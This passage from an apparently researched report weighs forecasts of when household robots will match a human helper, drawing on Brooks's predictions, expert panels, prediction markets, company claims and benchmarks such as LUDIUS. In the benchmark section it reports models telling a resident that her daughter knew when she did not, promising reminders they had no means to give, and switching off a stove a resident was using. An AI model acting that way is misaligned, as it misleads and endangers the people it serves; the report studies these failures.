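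The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave a claim and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose Brooks is right that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028. He gave no probabilities, but a flat prediction amounts to 100%, which would score 0. A cautious forecaster who said 85% in 2018 would score 0.02, and an enthusiast who said 40% would score 0.36. Brooks would therefore earn little credit over the cautious forecaster, but much more over the enthusiast. How much he deserves overall depends on how many people were enthusiasts in 2018, and he recalls that many readers then thought him very pessimistic.

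Predictions that can fail by being too early are a harder test. Brooks expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models became widely known in that period, though he says he had no idea they would be the next big thing and was lucky with the date. He also expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, but they are not that frequent. His only robot prediction with a "by" date is for dexterous hands by 2040, to which he added "I hope!"

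His prediction about conversation is the closest to social ability. He expected a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, and doesn't fall into recognisable patterns, to appear in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and to be in use in 2025. At the start of 2024 he judged the prediction half fulfilled, because ChatGPT could talk without obvious patterns but had no lasting memory. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic. By then several chatbots stored notes about their users between conversations, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

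That is one difficulty with a forecaster who grades himself, even when he grades harshly. Another is that he decides what counts. In judging home navigation, he excludes small four-legged robots because he says they are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home. In judging driverless taxis, he counted services in which remote staff help the cars, although he had meant taxis without such help, and this looser standard worked against his own forecast. These choices look reasonable, but an independent judge would have set the rules beforehand and would not have declared any result eighteen months early.

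Brooks made an even looser prediction in 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He wrote that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to be close to people unless they get new types of mechanical systems. He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and no measurement could settle whether it is. The prediction also does not rule out meeting the household target by 2036, because a robot on wheels with a simple gripper could do the light duties in the trial.

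Distant forecasts have a different problem, which is that nobody can fully check them yet. In 2009 Neal Roese and Eyal Amir published a fifty-year forecast for androids, and nobody can make a final judgment of it until 2059. Brooks's date for a robot as attentive as a dog can't be tested until 2048 unless such a robot arrives early. His record on stairs and lifting is decent evidence of how well he forecasts robots' physical abilities, but much weaker evidence of how well he forecasts their attentiveness.

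### Four time scales

Much of Brooks's caution comes from a general view of how technology spreads. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separates four processes that people tend to treat as one.

New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 and had settled on the dominant kind by 1960, but neural networks became the main method for labelling images only in 2012. After a breakthrough, researchers often rush into the area and produce a notable refinement every six months or so.

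Hype spreads much faster. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but soon afterwards almost all the AI advertisements he saw there were about agents.

Software takes twenty years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Waymo, the leading US operator of driverless taxis, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. A technology needs more than fifty years of deployment at scale to reshape an economy, as electricity and container shipping did.

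These lengths help in judging the gaps between milestones. Ana and Ben expect the household robot to go on sale in 2041 and to be in common use by 2056, fifteen years later. If hardware needs more than twenty years to go from first sale to common use, common use would come after 2061. The six-monthly gold rush also shows how a forecaster who watches only the laboratory can go wrong, because the laboratory's pace in a good year is no guide to the pace of the whole process.

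But the four lengths are a rule of thumb based on examples Brooks picked himself. When a reader of his post asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. That doesn't answer the question, because adoption could be speeding up. His own scorecard includes a case that surprised him, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. He puts that growth at 38% a year and calls it very high for a complex technology.

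At that rate, if 100,000 US homes had the household robot in 2041, it would take about 15 years to reach 13 million, or one in ten of the country's roughly 130 million households (1.38¹⁵ ≈ 125). That fits Ana and Ben's date of 2056. If only 10,000 homes had it in 2041, it would take about 22 years. Their date is therefore possible but fairly optimistic, because it needs both a large launch and growth as fast as one of the fastest cases Brooks knows.

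### What expert panels forecast

A panel has some advantages over one veteran. It gives probabilities, it shows how much its members disagree, and no member is the only one grading their own predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

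*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes a forecast of how many people will use AI for companionship, meaning emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The median expert expected 15% of US adults to report doing so at least daily by 2030, and 30% by 2040, compared with 6% in a July 2025 poll. A chatbot on a phone counts, so the forecast could come true even if no robot ever entered a home. People can also use a companion every day without thinking that it behaves as well as a person would.

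The panel's most quoted date is for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition doesn't cover robots, so AGI could arrive before or after a robot that can pass the household trial.

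The 2050 date also assumes that a majority of panellists will come to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, a condition that people who quote the date often leave out. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which on the panel's figures happens in the late 2050s. These results are approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

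A median also hides how unsure each expert is and how much experts differ. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. A reader who consulted one expert at random would see only that expert's uncertainty, and might end up far too confident.

The panel also forecast a broad "rapid progress" scenario for the end of 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best human abilities across most domains, and experts gave it 23% on average. In one version of the Institute's wording, robots can by then assist in any home or factory in the world, which is closer to the household target than forecasts about office work are. But panellists were estimating which of three scenarios would best match the world, so the 23% is not the probability of such robots. The rapid scenario could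 be the best match even if the robots didn't exist, and they could also arrive in a world that fell short of the rest of the description.

So far, the panel's early forecasts for software look slow. In 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a model had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, a harder tier with problems meant to take experts weeks or months. In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

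Brooks says he has mostly been too optimistic about robots. The two records are short and cover different things, but together they suggest that mainstream dates may be too late for software and too early for physical work in homes. The household target needs both, so its date depends on whichever comes later.

The forecast from AI Impacts' survey is an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better than people. This target is broader than the panel's because "every task" includes physical ones. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviews forecasts by several groups of experts and concludes that each group has weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. It also finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, so when a survey was done matters nearly as much as who was surveyed.

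### Forecasting sites

Metaculus has questions about actual robots, and anyone can see how the forecasts change. Quoting only the median of these forecasts leaves out a wide range of dates. On 24 October 2025, the median for a general household robot was August 2032, based on 53 forecasters, and the middle half of the distribution ran from April 2029 to June 2038, about nine years. On 20 October, the median for Tesla's humanoid was May 2029, based on 161 forecasters, and the middle half ran from July 2027 to June 2033, about six years.

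The Metaculus range for household robots can be compared with the prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, which stood at 49% for "before 2030" in December 2025. Metaculus put a quarter of the probability before April 2029 and half before August 2032. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 30% falls before 2030. The two crowds differed by almost twenty percentage points on nearly the same question, less than two months apart. Their resolution rules may differ in ways that matter, or one crowd may be more prone to overoptimism. Either way, neither forecast should be treated as accurate to the nearest five percentage points.

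Some forecasts have changed a lot. Metaculus' forecast for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, its question about a robot under $20,000 that learns from video, rose from about 42% with 70 forecasters on 20 October 2025 to 74% with 112 on 21 July 2026. Many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, so the price requirement is now the easier one to meet.

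The forecast for a robot that can change a baby's nappy moved later instead. In October 2024, the median date for one to go on sale was June 2040, with the middle half running from May 2033 to December 2060. A year later, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) had a median of July 2041. Only 17 people had answered by the first date and 18 by the second, so one new forecaster could have caused the shift. Still, it is consistent with what Brooks reports from homes. Cheap robots are arriving sooner than forecasters expected, but there is no sign that robots that can safely handle a person are doing the same.

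### Dates from companies

Executives set the most ambitious dates, and they have the most to gain from them, since a company that needs investors' money has to promise a large market soon. *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), a promotional report, collects predictions from conversations with Elon Musk, the robot maker Brett Adcock and two investors. The lowest prediction is a billion humanoids by 2040, and Musk's is the highest. The report says he also predicted a price of $20,000 per robot. Neither the number of robots nor their price indicates whether people would want their company.

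Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America projects shipments of 1.2 million humanoids worldwide that year, for all purposes, and banks are not usually pessimistic about this market. Brooks says no technology has ever come close to spreading as fast as the company head expects. He made much the same pitch himself on a slide in 1998, for a humanoid his students had started building six years earlier.

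Some people in the industry are more cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which the technology chief of Agility Robotics said his firm was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. In August 2026 Fortune reported that the head of a company known for backflipping robots thought robots were still years from their "ChatGPT moment", even though the company's shares had risen 460%. Such remarks deserve more weight than the promises because they go against the speaker's interest. They are also vague, since "years" could mean three or fifteen.

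Company dates are most useful for the product milestone, where the company controls part of the outcome. A firm that says it will start selling a robot next year can make that true by selling a poor one, or one that a remote worker controls in difficult situations, so the announcement is very weak evidence about the household target.

### Which forecasts bear on the household target

The table sets the forecasts side by side. Ranges cover the middle half of the distribution.

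| Source and date | Target | Milestone | Forecast | Bearing on the household target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | Gets around almost any US home | Demonstration; expensive product; affordable product | Not before 2026; 2030; 2035 | Covers a skill the robot needs, but no social ability |
| Brooks, 2018 | Physical help for elderly people | In use | Not before 2028 | Little: the trial involves no lifting or washing |
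| Brooks, 2018 | Seems as attentive as a dog | Not stated | Not before 2048 | Indirect: suggests an earliest date |
| Brooks, 2018 | Understands people as a six-year-old does | Not stated | Not before 2050 | Indirect, if behaviour is the test |
| AI Impacts, published 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Feasible | 50% by 2047 | Indirect: includes a live-in helper's work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Non-physical work | Product | 2050 (2039–2065), if before 2100 | None: no body |
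| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | AI used daily for companionship | Common use | 15% of US adults by 2030, 30% by 2040 | None: a chatbot is enough |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | Developed | August 2032 (2029–2038) | Chores only |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Tesla's humanoid | Product | May 2029 (2027–2033) | None: no standard of conduct |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Changes a baby's nappy | Product | July 2041 | Little: mostly a test of safe handling |
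| Metaculus, July 2026 | Learns from video, under $20,000 | Product | 74% before 2030 | None: price and learning only |
| A humanoid company's head, cited by Brooks | Humanoids in homes | Common use | 10% of US households by 2030 | None: no standard of conduct |

Three of these forecasts constrain the date for the household target, though none is about it directly, and they conflict. A machine that could do every task better than people could also do a live-in helper's job, tact included. So researchers who give that an even chance by 2047 ought to give the household robot at least an even chance by then. Their much later date for automating all occupations is a reason not to rely heavily on this forecast. A robot whose conduct is acceptable as often as a human helper's would presumably seem at least as attentive as a dog, and Brooks says no robot will seem that attentive before 2048. His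 date for a six-year-old's understanding also implies a late arrival if the test is what the robot does, such as remembering which member of the family doesn't yet know about the surprise party. If he means real inner understanding, his date has no bearing on the trial.

Ana's expected demonstration date of 2036 is compatible with the survey but at least twelve years too early by Brooks's forecast. She can give weight to both. If she has not already allowed for his view, and thinks there is a one in four chance that he is right about the dog, her probability of a pass before 2033 falls from 30% to 0.75 × 30%, or 22.5%. One in four may be too high or too low, since his earliest dates have held for stairs and lifting, but nobody has yet been able to test one for attentiveness. The August 2032 date for a household robot on Metaculus should change her estimate much less, because a robot could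 load dishwashers for years before anyone trusted it with a secret.

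## Measuring how far today's robots are from the target

Researchers can't yet check a forecast for 2048, but they can test today's robots. Each test available in late 2026 covers only part of what the household trial requires. Tests of social judgement mostly use simulated homes, which leave out physical mishaps such as a cup slipping, and tests of physical work mostly don't include people the robot could offend.

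### Social judgement in a simulated home

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how often vision-language models respond well in 750 situations like this one: a resident tying their shoes by the door says that it is raining. Whether a household robot should bring an umbrella, a rain jacket or nothing depends on what that person told it on earlier mornings.

The 750 scored episodes are divided into six sets, each covering a simulated week. Three sets of 150 episodes follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three sets, of 100 episodes each, focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on one Korean family's customs at Lunar New Year. Another 210 unscored episodes supply background, such as a drink preference that somebody mentions on Tuesday and the robot needs on Thursday.

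The test covers 15 social skills. They include reading expressions, noticing that a conversation is over, theory of mind, following house rules, and treating people according to their relationships. Others are easier to overlook, such as taking a hint, admitting that a task is impossible, and dropping a task halfway when somebody changes their mind.

1. The simulator gives the model a panoramic picture from the robot's head, the time, and whatever the residents have said.
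2. The model issues commands, such as speaking, walking to a person, picking something up or handing it over.
3. A second language model plays the residents. It picks a reaction that the designers approved in advance or, if none fits, makes one up or stays silent.
4. The episode usually ends after two to four simulated minutes, and software scores the record of what happened.

The robot passes an episode only if it meets every required criterion. Wherever possible, the software checks facts. For example, when Margaret asks for her usual bowl, the robot passes if she is holding the blue one at the end, because the green one is Arthur's. The software alone scores 272 of the 450 episodes in the three household sets. In another 129, a language model judges what the robot said, for instance whether it revealed a secret, hinted at it or lied about it. Another 19 use both methods, and in the remaining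 30 the model rates emotional support from 1 to 7, with 5 as the pass mark. To check the model's judgments, Kim and colleagues had three people mark 50 items independently. The model agreed with the majority on 46 of them, about as often as the people agreed with each other.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, passed 24.3% of the episodes. The company's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed 83.5%, the highest score. Five other leading models scored between 75.9% and 82.0%, and the best model with openly available weights scored 69.3%.

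All the leading models did worst on the episodes with several people, where Astra passed 77%. Kim and colleagues also averaged the scores for each skill over the best models from six developers. The lowest averages, between 63% and 68%, were for relationships, theory of mind and negotiation. Remembering people's preferences averaged 87.4%, so the models were much better at recalling what someone had said than at working out what someone else didn't know. In about half of the leading models' theory-of-mind failures, the robot didn't correct a resident's outdated belief about where something was before the resident acted on it.

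Some of the failures would matter a lot in a real home. In one episode Nadia, who uses a wheelchair, feels shaky and asks for something sweet. The robot has to bring her food and fetch her daughter Claire from the bedroom. Astra brought an apple but called Claire from too far away to be heard, so she never came. Claude Fable 5.2 made the same mistake and then told Nadia that Claire knew. In another episode a roommate asks the robot to make sure she stops what she is doing at 10:20. The robot has no alarm or timer, but all six leading models promised to come and tell her.

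### What 83.5% is worth

LUDO robotics made the test with the games company KRAFTON and Seoul National University. The company has an interest in how ready household robots seem, but the results do not make its own work look good. The model that the team trained specially for such situations scored 52.9%, up from 26.8% before training. Kim and colleagues also warn that the gain is not evidence of better social reasoning outside the test.

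The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. People reviewed the episodes and checked the judge, but they did not take the test. The household target compares a robot with a human helper, so the robot's score alone is not enough to measure its distance from the target. If a good helper would pass 98% of the episodes, Astra is 14.5 points short. If the helper would pass only 88%, perhaps because some episodes have more than one reasonable answer, Astra is already within the trial's five-point margin. The designers tried to give each episode a single appropriate outcome, but they acknowledge that this simplifies situations where several responses would be appropriate.

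The scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs and memory and turns its output into robot commands. Kim and colleagues measured this on the three household sets, using the same earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, throughout. With a minimal harness, the model passed 46.2%. Clearer tools for issuing commands raised this to 67.0%, a searchable memory to 77.4%, and better instructions and labelled faces to 79.5%. Much of the first and largest gain came from getting the model to use the speech command, because with the minimal harness it often wrote replies that residents couldn't hear.

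A month in a real home would be harder than the simulation. The simulator identifies the speaker for the model, provides still pictures instead of continuous video, and pauses while the model computes its response. Before each episode, the robot also receives a corrected history of the week, in which it always behaved properly. A robot that gave away a surprise party on Monday therefore starts Tuesday with no record of the mistake, whereas a real family would remember it. The simulation is probably harder in one respect, because its designers chose difficult situations, such as keeping a secret from one spouse while helping the other, and many moments in an ordinary day are easier.

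Moving to another home can also expose new mistakes. *HomeLoop* (2026) reports tests of an open model called Gemma in another household simulator, with a main house and ten additional homes. Gemma passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. Even a fairly reliable model could have many such failures, since a task with a 90% chance of success in each of seven homes would still fail in at least one of them about half the time. Gemma's forbidden interventions are more worrying. It made none in the main house but made them in 15 episodes elsewhere, and in seven of the eight homes with a cooking task it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. The leading models may do better, since they are well ahead of Gemma on LUDIUS, but a score from a few households is a poor guide to how a model will do in others.

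### Extending the trend

Between the two OpenAI scores, from May 2024 to September 2026, failures fell from 75.7% to 16.5% in about 27.7 months. If they fell at a constant rate, they halved every 27.7 / log₂(75.7 / 16.5) months, or about every 12.6 months. If that rate continued, failures would fall from 16.5% to 1% after about four more halvings, or 51 months, reaching 1% in December 2030.

This date is weak, mainly because it rests on two points. Many different curves pass through the same two points, so they can't show that progress was steady or will continue. Doing the same calculation separately for each set of episodes also gives quite different answers.

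| Episodes | GPT-4o failures | Astra failures | Halving time | Failures reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 75.7% | 16.5% | 12.6 months | December 2030 |
| Older couple | 72.7% | 8.0% | 8.7 months | November 2028 |
| Engaged couple | 75.3% | 18.7% | 13.8 months | July 2031 |
| Roommates | 78.7% | 16.0% | 12.1 months | September 2030 |
| Several people | 87.0% | 23.0% | 14.4 months | February 2032 |
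| Safety | 78.0% | 22.0% | 15.2 months | April 2032 |
| One family's customs | 63.0% | 15.0% | 13.4 months | January 2031 |

The dates span more than three years, even though the models, the harness and the method are the same. The latest dates are for safety and for dealing with several people, and a household robot needs both. Assuming a constant halving time also means assuming that the remaining failures are as easy to remove as the earlier ones were. One reason to doubt that is that six models from four developers all made the false promise about 10:20.

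Another objection is that GPT-4o failed partly because it wrote replies without issuing the command to speak. Learning to use a command is a much smaller achievement than learning tact. Just rewriting a different model's instructions raised its score from 26.8% to 39.6% and cut the number of episodes in which it never spoke from 463 to 218.

The published scores allow a partial check. Kim and colleagues also had the judge decide whether the robot was attempting an appropriate response, even if the robot never said it aloud or failed to carry it out. Averaged over all episodes, GPT-4o did this 53.3% of the time and Astra 89.3%. The failure rate fell from 46.7% to 10.7%, halving every 13 months, and would reach 1% in May 2030 if that pace continued. So unspoken replies explain much of GPT-4o's low score but do not seem to explain the speed of the improvement. However, this measure depends entirely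 on the judge, and when the team repeated 126 of its verdicts three more times, seven changed.

The test probably can't measure a failure rate as low as 1%, which would be seven or eight of its 750 episodes. The judge helps to decide 273 of those episodes. If it wrongly failed a flawless robot in 8% of the 273, in line with how often its verdicts differ from people's, the robot would appear to fail about 3% of the whole test.

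The household target doesn't require a 1% failure rate either. Suppose human helpers would pass 95% of the episodes. A robot that passed 90% would be within the five-point margin, and on the same trend failures would fall to 10% in June 2027. The same two scores can therefore give a forecast of 2027 or 2030, depending on the pass mark. Both dates are for social judgement in a simulator, and a robot that lives with a family needs much more than that.

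### Timing, face and gesture

A person who asks a real robot a question has to wait while it produces an answer. Among these tests, the best measurements of that delay come from ARISE, the software that *From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* describes for the humanoid Sophia. ARISE gives Sophia a modern multimodal model, a long-term memory and the ability to start a conversation.

In 40 short pieces of dialogue, Sophia took 5.2 seconds on average to start answering after the person stopped speaking. The model's processing took 3.3 seconds, and producing the voice and facial movements took 1.9. Passing the commands to the robot's motors took 0.003 seconds. The delay would have been 13.9 seconds if the software had generated the whole voice track and then the facial movements before playing them, as a simpler version did.

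People usually answer each other within a fraction of a second, so five seconds is a long silence. The delay may not matter much when somebody asks about the weather, but it matters when a child reaches for a hot pan, and a comforting remark can sound insincere if it comes that late. Faster computers and smaller models will probably shorten the delay, but the responses may get worse. The models that did well on LUDIUS ran in simulated time with no limit on how long they could reason, so their scores don't measure how well they would do with half a second.

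Twenty people who had never met the robot rated its conversation on a five-point scale. They followed a prepared script but could ask follow-up questions. The full system averaged 4.38 for overall quality and 4.34 for giving appropriate responses. Without the camera, the score for appropriateness fell to 2.90. Without long-term memory, the score for consistency with earlier parts of the conversation fell from 4.25 to 3.29. When the robot could no longer speak first, engagement fell from 4.31 to 3.12. Participants met the versions in random order without knowing which was which, so this is good evidence that sight, memory and initiative each help.

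It is much weaker evidence of how far Sophia is from human social ability. There was no comparison with a human in the robot's role, so a score of 4.38 out of 5 does not mean 88% of human quality. A first meeting with Sophia is also a novelty, and a partly scripted conversation leaves out most of what makes family life difficult.

A separate study, again with 20 people, covered gestures. ARISE builds them from 37 tested postures. It proposes three sequences for each reply, and a second program chooses one and corrects it if needed. Participants rated the movements 3.92 for naturalness and 4.22 for expressiveness. Without the second program, naturalness dropped to 3.00. Ratings rose as the researchers enlarged the library from 8 postures to 37 but hardly changed at 45, so more postures alone probably won't make Sophia seem more natural.

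*From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction* lists the mechanical face as a separate limit, because its motors can't reproduce subtle expressions. That may matter less for the household target, since people can still read a simple, stylised face. Gaze is harder to do without, because people use it to tell whether somebody is listening and whom a remark is for. The ARISE participants did not rate gaze separately. In LUDIUS the robot can turn to face a speaker, but the test doesn't score where the robot looks from one moment to the next.

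### Contact with people

The trial's light duties involve touch less often than speech, but the robot can't avoid it. Someone will take a cup from its hand, a toddler will grab its arm, and two people will try to pass it in a corridor. LUDIUS records whether the robot shows courtesy and common sense by handing over scissors with the point facing away, but the simulator can't show whether a real arm would press too hard or let go too soon.

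Trials with older people are more relevant because they involve real robots and real users. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports on a 2025 systematic review of 41 studies on robots for emotional support, communication, physical help and health. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. But a robot can help people without behaving as a human helper would, as PARO does when it comforts people without speaking. Measures of mood are therefore a poor way to judge whether a robot behaved acceptably, though they are good evidence that people might want a robot that falls well short of the household target.

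### Work in unfamiliar homes

The largest recent test of a humanoid in real homes comes from Figure, a Californian robot maker. In September 2026 the company reported that its robot had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes it had never entered. According to Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. A version that had not first learned from a large collection of videos of people completed about 8%.

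Figure was testing whether the robot could do three chores in new rooms and with new objects after practising them elsewhere. The robot had to put away every toy, fold and store every towel, or make the whole bed, and partial success counted as failure. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

This is impressive progress on a problem that has held household robots back for decades, but the company was testing its own product, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results had not been independently peer reviewed. If the robot had an independent 56% chance of completing each of the three chores, it would finish all three on about 18% of days. None of the chores required it to deal with a resident who wanted the toys left where they were. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the 183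 failures were dangerous and how many were minor, such as a single towel left on the floor.

A smaller field test is closer to the trial's duties of fetching things and passing on messages. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how Schulze and colleagues ran a wheeled robot with one arm in an elderly-care facility and a university office building in 2025. The robot carried things, delivered messages, opened doors and took lifts. It succeeded in 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 at the other, or about 86% overall. Public corridors are tidier than most family homes, but the robot had to work among people who were not there to help it.

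Rivière and Denain (2026) graded six household tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, using evidence that came mostly from robot makers. They rated folding laundry and tidying a bedroom as validated in the laboratory. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the rubbish still had significant limits in the laboratory, and cooking was at an early research stage. Robots were generally two to ten times slower than people, which is tolerable when the family is out but less so when someone is waiting for their glasses.

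The language models that do well at social judgement are much worse at controlling a body directly. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tasks (42%). In a test that required sitting down, it found the target in six episodes, and in five it came within 20 centimetres and gave the command to sit, but it never succeeded. In LUDIUS, the same model only has to name an object within reach, and the simulator picks it up. A practical robot would probably use a model like Astra to decide what to do and a specialised system to move the arms, as several makers' robots already do.

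### Work without remote operation

The robots already offered to households are hard to judge because remote operation hides what the machine can't do. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. According to Market Business News, buyers could order it for $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries due in 2026. 1X says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult chores.

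*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks. This outside judgement is stronger evidence than a promotional video, but it does not measure how often the operator stepped in. Cleaning robots from another company, Loki Robotics, worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. Rivière and Denain note that many unusual situations there also required remote operation.

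*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that much of the remote operator's work, beyond steering the robot, consists of interpreting what the household wants, deciding where things belong, checking the result and dealing with interruptions. A company might soon be able to hand some of this work to a model like those that do well on LUDIUS, and the need for remote operators could then fall faster than progress with robot hands would suggest. A useful measure would be the number of remote interventions per robot per day, published for ordinary customers. To meet the household target, this number has to be zero for 30 days.

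### How much do robot hands hold things back?

Brooks is pessimistic about robot dexterity largely because of touch. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip before anything slips. A video of somebody opening a jar doesn't record the forces on their fingers. Brooks argues that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers first found good ways to capture the right data, and that they have not done this for touch. He therefore expects that robots that learn mainly by watching people will remain clumsy.

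Some results from robot-learning laboratories count against the strongest version of this argument. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for robots, showed a robot inserting and turning a key to open a lock, a task one roboticist called extremely hard without force sensing. Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots also folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items, such as jeans, with 75%. Figure's jump from 8% to 56% came from training on videos of people, the kind of data Brooks thinks is not enough.

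The same results also show how far robots still have to go. In the demonstration with a key, the robot was about five times slower than a person and was not shown opening unfamiliar locks. Physical Intelligence's success rate averaged about 52% across the set of difficult tasks that included this one. DYNA Robotics' robot reached 99.4% when it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, but the napkins were all alike. Robots seem to have more trouble with variety than with delicate movements. A robot can learn one fine movement well and still fail when the lock, fabric or room changes.

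Touch may be part of the solution. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms for new skills such as picking out single pills. Figure would have had little reason to add touch sensors if it thought vision was enough, so Brooks is probably right that touch matters, though he may be wrong about how long it will take to add. Researchers could test how much touch helps by training the same robot on the same chores with and without touch sensors, then comparing the two versions in homes new to both. Figure's comparison with and without human videos used this design.

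The dispute matters less for the household target, since the trial's light duties need a reliable grip but little finer skill.

### The parts together

Strong social judgement can't make up for poor handling when a task requires both. Suppose a resident asks for something from another room. If the robot has an 83.5% chance of understanding what to do and an 86% chance of completing the errand, and the two are independent, it succeeds about 72% of the time. These figures come from different machines in different settings, so the result is only illustrative. But if human helpers succeed 95% of the time, the robot needs to succeed 90% of the time, which requires about 95% on each part. With perfect social judgement and no improvement in handling, it would still succeed only 86% of the time.

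The rapid rise in simulated scores is a reason for Ana to give less weight to Brooks's view that no robot will seem as attentive as a dog before 2048. If she reduced that weight from one in four to one in ten, her probability of a pass before 2033 would rise from 22.5% to 27%. But the slow replies, the 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes and the continuing need for remote operators are reasons to lower that probability. She has no good way to calculate the net effect, so leaving her estimate at 22.5% seems reasonable.

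| Component | Tested where | Result | What the test leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgement | Simulated homes (Kim and colleagues) | Astra passed 83.5% of 750 episodes | How people would score; real residents |
| Dealing with several people | Simulated homes (Kim and colleagues) | Astra passed 77% of 100 episodes | Lasting quarrels and loyalties |
| Keeping up a relationship | Simulated weeks with corrected histories (Kim and colleagues) | Good recall of preferences: 87.4% on average | A full month; the effects of the robot's own mistakes |
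| Timing in conversation | Sophia, 40 pieces of dialogue (*From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*) | Reply began after 5.2 seconds | Social judgement with less than a second to think |
| Gesture and expression | Sophia, 20 raters (*From Social Reasoning to Embodied Interaction*) | 3.92 out of 5 for natural movement | Comparison with a person; gaze |
| Safe touch | Simulated handovers only (Kim and colleagues) | No separate score | Force, timing and accidents with real people |
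| Chores in unfamiliar homes | 30 real homes, tested by the maker (Леви) | 237 of 420 attempts, or 56% | Independent repetition; residents with their own wishes |
| Fetching and messages | Care facility and offices (*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*) | About 86% of 119 runs | Clutter, pets and children in private homes |
| Work without remote operation | Outside assessment of NEO (*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*) | Operator needed for most tasks | Interventions per day over a month |

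## Learning from earlier funding rises and cuts

Ana's 22.5% chance of a pass before 2033 assumes that funding for the work continues. The chance would presumably rise with more funding and fall if funding stopped, and earlier rises and cuts are the obvious evidence of how much it would change.

Inventors have long claimed that they could build such robots if they had the money. *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised?* (Bartneck, 2024) describes a 1966 BBC programme about life in 1976 that featured Mabel, a household robot that could wake its owner and announce visitors. Its inventor, Meredith Thring, said the technical problems were solvable and a full version would cost a million pounds, which he didn't have. But people were operating Mabel like a puppet, and its hand was a stick that somebody wiggled. An inventor who never gets the money can always blame the lack of it, so it matters whether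 a shortage of money stopped an approach that was working or backers gave up on a technology that wasn't ready.

### Edinburgh and the Lighthill report

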